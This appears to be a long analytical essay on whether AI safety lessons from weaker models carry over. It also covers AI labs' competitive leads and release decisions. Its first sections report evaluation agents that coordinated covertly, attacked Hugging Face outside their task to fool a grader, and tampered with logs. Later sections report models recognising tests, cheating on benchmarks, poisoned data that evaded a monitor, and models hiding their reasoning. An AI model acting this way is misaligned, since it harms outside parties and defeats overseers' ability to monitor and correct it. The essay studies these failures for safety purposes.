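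The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

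OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

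The agents soon worked out the hidden codes. But they had read about the benchmark online and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the codes, so they set out to fool it. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had obtained the codes, so they had no need to fool it.

Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. One stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

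The damage was limited. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI locked away the research model, moved staff to security work and delayed training its next models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

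OpenAI now isolates such tests more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

### A warning that worked, or one that didn't

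OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and people who think failures are instructive have a good case here. Nobody was hurt, and researchers learned things that no ordinary test had shown them, such as how readily agents adopt one another's goals. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. (Some of that may be hindsight, since it had improved its monitoring to detect this kind of behaviour during the investigation.)

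The dates support a more pessimistic reading. Agents left the first message in the software store on 12 May, during training. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the store. A security team began to investigate the next day and later rebuilt the store. This erased the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't know existed. Testing resumed, and the agents soon had a new board. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI had built safeguards for its long-running model but left them off because it was measuring hacking ability.

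The earlier failures contained the lesson, but OpenAI didn't use it in time. The third premise is slightly different, since it concerns what failures can teach, but a lesson that reaches the wrong team doesn't help at a critical try either. OpenAI wasn't unusually careless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, missed a case from January, which it found only in August. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

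Amodei regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment, which is his main reason for wanting time to study them. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A week's delay in noticing such a swarm would matter far more than the same delay does now.

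Two tests give some evidence of how widely the corrections apply. OpenAI modelled one on the incident, testing whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test in simulated networks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 29.2% of those runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when researchers stated the limits more explicitly. Astra's rate may be higher simply because a more capable model succeeds more often at an attack that both would attempt. Still, its 0% on OpenAI's test didn't mean that it had learned to stay within bounds generally.

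### Fixes found by AI

If people are slow to turn failures into fixes, AI may be faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from them.

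The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

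When the agents worked against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so lessons seem to carry over better when they come from several different tests.

Another experiment came closer to the situation in the third premise, where people use existing AI to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, using around 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. However, the step up in capability was small, from 156 to 158 on one index.

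These agents can only work on a failure that somebody has already noticed and can measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through long periods of further training on other tasks, during which Pachocki expects good patterns to weaken. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running a method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. Errors could be harder to catch where no benchmark exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research meant to deceive them.

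### Models that recognise a test

A good test score is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that the internal activity of all six distinguishes tests from real use. A model's answers may not reveal this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers reworded test questions until a model's answers about whether it was in a test were worse than chance. A simple detector could still identify tests almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, its behaviour changed on three other tasks. Random alterations of the same size had none of these effects.

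This doesn't show that models behave well only because they recognise tests. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed test recognition in two models, and neither tried harder to preserve itself. In one, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate of self-preserving choices fell from 33% to 22%, although its results varied a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being in a test unusually often and rarely chose to preserve itself, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was well behaved or merely careful during tests.

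Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that some models misbehave in response to cues that researchers expect it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related finding from a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on the most flawed tasks it could find. This model cheated freely on graded tasks but normally refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary version. When researchers told it that it was being graded on those requests, it often complied.

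Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the frontier, but the problem seems to be growing in frontier models too. According to Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. In November, OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

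### Training data that looked harmless

Developers also screen the data they train models on. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this defence by telling Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model while getting past a monitor much like the one Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each set had up to 5,000 examples, and the researchers rejected any set in which the monitor flagged more than 100 examples or more than a tenth of them.

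With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Each example looked innocent, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of them. After training on questions about a school of beekeeping that disturbs the hive as little as possible, the model refused to switch on a safety monitor and called it a thought-surveillance device. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

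The contest was deliberately one-sided, since Claude had full access to the monitor and its data didn't have to resemble real training data. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. The result therefore gives little idea of how often this would happen by accident, but it does show that data can pass a check designed around known dangers and still be dangerous. However, researchers found the weakness in a safe experiment, before anyone had deployed a model trained on such data, and they can use the examples to improve the monitor.

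### Losing sight of the reasoning

Researchers learned so much from the Hugging Face incident partly because they could read the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the inquiry would have been much harder without it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). The agents had tampered with records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, in what seem to have been small trials, but made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

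Later models may not leave such clear evidence. In March 2026 OpenAI was reassured by how poorly its models controlled their written reasoning when asked to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time in long passages. For shorter passages, Financial Express reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Within six months, a reassuring finding about weaker models was no longer true of stronger ones, which is probably the clearest support so far for the third premise.

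OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Forkast reports that monitoring based only on a model's actions has improved. Part of the decline may be a matter of choice. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an OpenAI study that attributes it to design, training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. A company could pay more for a model that writes out more of its reasoning, but its competitors might not.

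### What no safe experiment can show

Yudkowsky pointed out a limit that applies to all these results. People can experiment safely only on an AI too weak to do irreversible harm. Better laboratories can narrow the gap between such an AI and one at a critical try, but they can't remove it.

Researchers could try to convince an AI that it has an opportunity to take over when it doesn't. This tests whether the AI would take such an opportunity, but only if it believes the opportunity is real, and more capable models are likely to be harder to fool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't give to models yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are.

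The number of tests also limits what they can show. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A thousand clean results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 failures among 10,000 agents. Even a few failures can matter, since one agent founded the main message board that hundreds of others used to attack Hugging Face.

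Some results should still persuade a reasonable person that safety lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. The evidence would be strong if researchers settled on a safety method in advance, outsiders chose the tests, and the method worked without adjustment on several generations of much stronger models. Correct predictions of how the next model would misbehave would also be important evidence, since OpenAI had to discover its long-running model's persistence by letting people use it. So would frontier models that continued to behave well when researchers suppressed their ability to recognise tests.

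The agents' attack on Hugging Face followed warning signs in training, where agents had been breaking the same rules since May. The opposite kind of evidence would be a model that passed every test, showed no warning signs in training and misbehaved only when it found a real opportunity.

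## How long leads last in the AI industry

The premise about first movers is easier to test than the one about failures, because companies have been releasing rival language models since 2023 and outsiders have ranked most of them. The results of Sytsma's simulations depended almost entirely on whether better AI widens its owner's lead by itself. If this were already happening, leads should be getting longer.

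### How often the leader changes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for a hundred days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, new leaders now appear more often but improve on the previous leader by less.

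A company can keep the lead by replacing its own top model, though. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Anthropic had lost the lead to o1-mini and didn't regain it until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, according to the news site ProPakistani. Which of those two models is ahead depends on the date of the data, because Epoch AI adjusts old scores as it adds benchmarks. In the data for its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, with a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences.

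User votes also show small margins. On the website Arena, people choose the better of two answers from anonymous models. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, lists the best scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the votes between them. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model, a lead that means winning at least 85% of the votes.

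The margins are wider on harder work. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 16.6% above the average model in Arena's ranking of agents, while GPT-5.5 was 8.7% above average, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Fable 5 also came first in all eight subject rankings by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently.

The contest remained unsettled. The same month, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects ranked the labs by their best model and put Google DeepMind seventh, behind two Chinese companies. In late October Artificial Analysis moved Google's Gemini 4 Carbon into first place, but by early December Anthropic was first again.

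### How far behind the followers are

Many of the followers publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can copy and run. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures their lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he counts the days between the release of the first public closed model to score at least as well as an open model and the release of the open model's weights. He uses one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index so that changes in the tests don't distort the comparison.

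By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day of its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Amazon's Ergo 175 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The lag then grows until somebody publishes a better open model. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had reached 93 days. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI uses its own index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute have estimated the lag for Chinese models, and NDTV's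 *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the institute's estimate.

| Who is behind whom | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights behind closed models | Index of over 50 benchmarks, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open weights behind closed models | Fixed index on the day of release, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Open weights behind closed models | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
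| Open weights behind closed models | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open weights behind closed models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese open weights behind closed models | AI Security Institute's estimate, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Index of over 50 benchmarks, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The AI Security Institute thinks it was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. On Arena, however, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns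 for open models. Developers of open models also learn partly by copying closed ones, so their progress should slow as they run out of things to copy.

Sources disagree more sharply about China. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed, with the two countries trading the lead since early 2025 and Anthropic only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI, however, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Stanford HAI relies on Arena, where many questions are easy enough for both models being compared to answer well. The 2.7% figure also means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero; the lead is about 40 points, or 56% of the votes. Epoch AI's benchmarks are probably the better guide to difficult technical work, which matters more for the premise about first movers.

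### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can train their models on published benchmark questions, deliberately or not, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60% of the weight fell on tests with private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also gives more weight to agentic tasks, so leaked questions may explain only part of the change. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights hadn't been released yet. The best models anyone could download scored 32, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

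Benchmarks also miss models that companies have not yet released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. By the time Claude 3 Opus came out, OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for about a year and a half, although its public lead was less than a year. Anthropic must also have had Claude 3 Opus for a while before releasing it. The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If the leader holds its model back for four months and the follower for one, a public lag of four months means a true lag of seven.

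Labs still have stronger models than the ones they sell. For example, OpenAI hadn't released the research model that did most of the attacking in the Hugging Face incident. The delay before release could add a few months to the eight-to-ten-month gap on private benchmarks, so the best open-weight models could easily be a year behind the best models inside American labs. The top labs are probably much closer to one another, but nobody outside them can measure this well.

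### What helps followers catch up

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the cheapest way to catch up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations and hinted at sanctions, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports. The White House also suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. Developers have few legal options against distillation. It is uncertain whether copyright covers models, so they accuse distillers of breaking their terms of service.

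Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days of Fable's release, which left Moonshot little time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the new index, and copying other models wouldn't by itself put it ahead of them.

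Theft could save a follower even more work. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. If the best closed models are about that size, a thief with a fast connection could copy one in an afternoon. Running it would be harder, since Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. People also steal plans. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

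Much knowledge spreads legally when people change jobs. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at or with OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, and about three years later Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead. Published research spreads further. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released the first GPT a year later. Leading labs now publish much less, but there is a limit to how much this slows followers. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them, and DeepSeek matched them 130 days later and published its own method.

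### What helps leaders pull away

Computing power is the most obvious advantage. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used about seven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, which got almost the same score eight and a half months later. A large advantage in computing thus gave OpenAI a lead of less than a year. DeepSeek presumably needed less computation because training methods had improved in the meantime.

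Leaders pay for computing out of revenue and investment, and both have grown enormously. Anthropic aimed to reach annualized revenue of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Fortune's November report on Anthropic's securities filing puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before. The filing also discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

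Commitments on this scale keep most newcomers out, but they could also ruin a leader whose growth slows. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.) OpenAI's finance chief has privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if its revenue didn't grow faster, according to reports that Axios cites.

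User data could also widen a lead, but so far users haven't all gone to the leader. @IT reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of companies' usage rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, so followers may be gaining usage without earning much money. They may also get little data from that usage, because anyone can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from the big labs.

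### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The remaining advantage is recursive self-improvement, which produced nearly all of the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations.

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and interpret them correctly. *TastyBench* explains that a model with good taste learns more from each experiment, so better taste has the same effect as more computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026) with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

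This is a demanding comparison, since Opus 5.5 had to beat the best human attempt each time, and it is direct evidence that AI can now do a part of research that people had expected to keep. It doesn't mean that labs are progressing 2.3 times as fast. Eight tasks can't represent everything a lab does, and the experts may have known less about them than a lab's own staff would about their own projects. If AI made half of the work 2.3 times as efficient and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.4 times as fast. (On the other hand, *TasteVal* holds the coding agent fixed, so it doesn't count the time AI already saves on programming.)

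In his AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

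Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is weak support for such a large change, although these forecasters had already been moving in the same direction. The forecast is also about when AI will automate research, so it could be right even if several labs reached that point within weeks of each other.

### How large a speed-up would make a lead last?

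Suppose one lab gets AI that multiplies its speed of research by *s*, and its nearest rival gets equally good AI *L* months later. During those months the leader does *sL* months' worth of research at the old pace. To be *G* years of old-pace research ahead when the rival's own speed-up begins, it therefore needs

*s* = 12*G*/*L*.

Nobody knows how large *G* has to be for a decisive strategic advantage, so the table uses three values. The largest, thirty years, is the figure Kokotajlo took from military history.

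| Lead before the rival speeds up | Speed-up needed for a 3-year gap | For a 10-year gap | For a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 times | 60 times | 180 times |
| 4 months | 9 times | 30 times | 90 times |
| 9 months | 4 times | 13 times | 40 times |
| 14 months | 2.6 times | 9 times | 26 times |

For a four-month lead to become even a three-year gap, research would have to go nine times as fast. To speed up all of research that much, AI would have to take over at least eight-ninths of the work, counting the time spent waiting for experiments to run. Opus 5.5 is nowhere near that. Less than a year of data on eight tasks is too little to project that its advantage in choosing experiments will keep doubling every three months, which would bring it to about 37 times within a year.

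As Kokotajlo's correction implies, the leader would still be only *L* months ahead once the rival had the same speed-up. The leader would have to make its advantage permanent within that time. Four months is very short for building weapons or factories but long enough for an attack on computer networks, which is one reason a lead in hacking is more worrying than a lead in most other things.

The calculation also assumes that the leader keeps its best research tools to itself. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, so many of its rivals can use it to speed up their own work without having built anything as good. A lab that wanted a lasting lead would have to stop selling its strongest models and would lose revenue it needs to pay for computing. A lab with a very large speed-up might accept that loss, and a government might pay it to stop selling. The public rankings would then stay close while the real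 gap widened, so short public leads are weaker evidence about the next few years than about the last three.

### A few winners instead of one

The record so far fits a small group of dominant companies better than a single winner. In September 2026 Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Google's return to the top the next month suggests that the group is at least slightly larger. But all three companies are American and can raise more money than almost anyone else. A newcomer can download a model that is some months old, but it would need roughly as much computing power as the leaders to overtake them.

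Axios reports that many people in the industry are betting on several labs winning, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that a single dominant lab would be the bigger concern. If two or three companies stay roughly level, competition limits what each can charge and its chances of taking power.

A market like this can still concentrate a lot of power, since a handful of executives, or a government that controlled their companies, could make decisions for everyone else. It also gives the companies little reason to slow down. When the lead changes every few weeks, a company in second place can always hope to take it with its next model, and the company in first place could lose it by waiting.

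## How the belief has shaped decisions to release models

Companies can also wait after training a model, by not letting outsiders use it. This usually costs them money, so release decisions are better evidence of what developers believe than their essays are. But a company may withhold a model either as practice for AGI or because it fears one specific kind of misuse, and a model that sounds too dangerous to sell also attracts good publicity.

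### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs before losing coherence. OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses and at first published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. This was a staged release, in which a model is released in steps, by size or by group of users.

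Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some suspected a publicity stunt, and that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. The suspicion was understandable, since OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demo while most researchers had to wait.

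But OpenAI had a good reason for caution that didn't depend on any theory of AGI. It was going to publish the model's weights, which it could never take back, and nobody knew what would happen once anyone could produce fluent text on demand. Waiting meant that researchers got the full model some months later. If the smaller versions had caused trouble, OpenAI could have withheld the largest one. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in February.

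### One leap or many steps

By 2023 OpenAI had a general policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that lessons from each would improve the safety of the next. In its plan for AGI that year, OpenAI wrote that it had to keep learning from less powerful versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It thus took the one-chance argument seriously and saw gradual release as a way to avoid having only one chance. It also thought that gradual release would give governments time to write rules, and that wide access would decentralise power. It said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race.

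In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted this policy with an older view. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a "discontinuous moment", when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The two views support opposite decisions about releasing models. If AGI arrives in one leap, the systems before it are too weak to do much harm, and a developer learns little from them about the system that comes after. It can still rehearse by treating a weak model as if it were dangerous, so that it has careful habits when it needs them. If AGI arrives in many steps, each model resembles the next, and its failures in everyday use are the best available guide to what will go wrong next. A developer that keeps the model in the laboratory doesn't see those failures.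 OpenAI concluded that in a world of many steps, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older view. Miles Brundage, who worked closely on that release and later left the company, objected that this got the history wrong. Nolan quotes his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, just as its current policy recommends, and that none of this assumed a leap. Brundage also thought the new account put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He feared that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

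Brundage is probably right about the history. OpenAI cited misuse as its reason for the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and the release fits iterative deployment well. Sutskever had taken a sudden takeoff seriously in 2016 and 2017, so some people at OpenAI may have thought of GPT-2 as a rehearsal, but the decision made sense without that idea. The many-steps view also predates 2025. OpenAI had already described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in its 2023 plan.

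OpenAI's reasoning has a weakness: even when capabilities grow gradually, lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last. The AI commentator Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions can stop working between one model and the next. Something like this happened in 2026, when it took only a few months for OpenAI's models to become much better at controlling their written reasoning. Zvi supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

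OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Its 2025 statement also allows for giving a risky model only to trusted users, or releasing tools the model has made instead of the model itself. More worryingly, OpenAI said in its 2023 plan that it expected the transition to superintelligence to go quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly. Lessons from the slow part would then have to hold in the fast part, but the third premise of the one-chance argument is that they won't.

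Iterative deployment also suits OpenAI commercially, because it sells access to its models. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave OpenAI an excuse to release things before making sure they were safe. OpenAI's policy and its need for revenue usually favour the same decision, so no one can tell from its releases which matters more to it. Its decisions to hold something back, such as suspending the long-running model in 2026, are better evidence that it is sincere about the policy.

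### The first Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so the company continued its internal safety tests. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun.

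Amodei's decision depended mainly on what he expected rivals to do. In remarks that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were. Holding back could prevent a race only if those companies held back too, so Amodei was relying on them to disprove the premise that somebody will always go ahead. Within months, another company went ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest one reason why such restraint is fragile, which is that it works best when each firm can see that the other has stopped. Rivals can't easily see that a company has quietly decided not to launch a product.

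This is one of the hardest of these decisions to explain by commercial motives. Perrigo thinks it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei says the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. But these accounts date from 2024 and 2026 and rely largely on Amodei, whose company gained a reputation for caution from the episode. Nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, so Amodei may have thought he was giving up much less than he did.

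Amodei believes that the world "gained a few months", and told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". A few months matter only if people use them, as Anthropic did for testing. The launch of ChatGPT also helped by alerting regulators to dangers he had worried about for years.

Zvi calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" and thinks its main effects were to increase spending on AI and to turn OpenAI into a product company with far more capital. These effects have little to do with whether AGI arrives in one leap or many steps. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI discusses ChatGPT's launch only as a setback or a chance to learn about safety, and doesn't mention its effect on competitors. This omission is serious because OpenAI's 2023 plan gave a faster and less safe race as a possible reason to stop releasing models.

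### A company with nothing to sell

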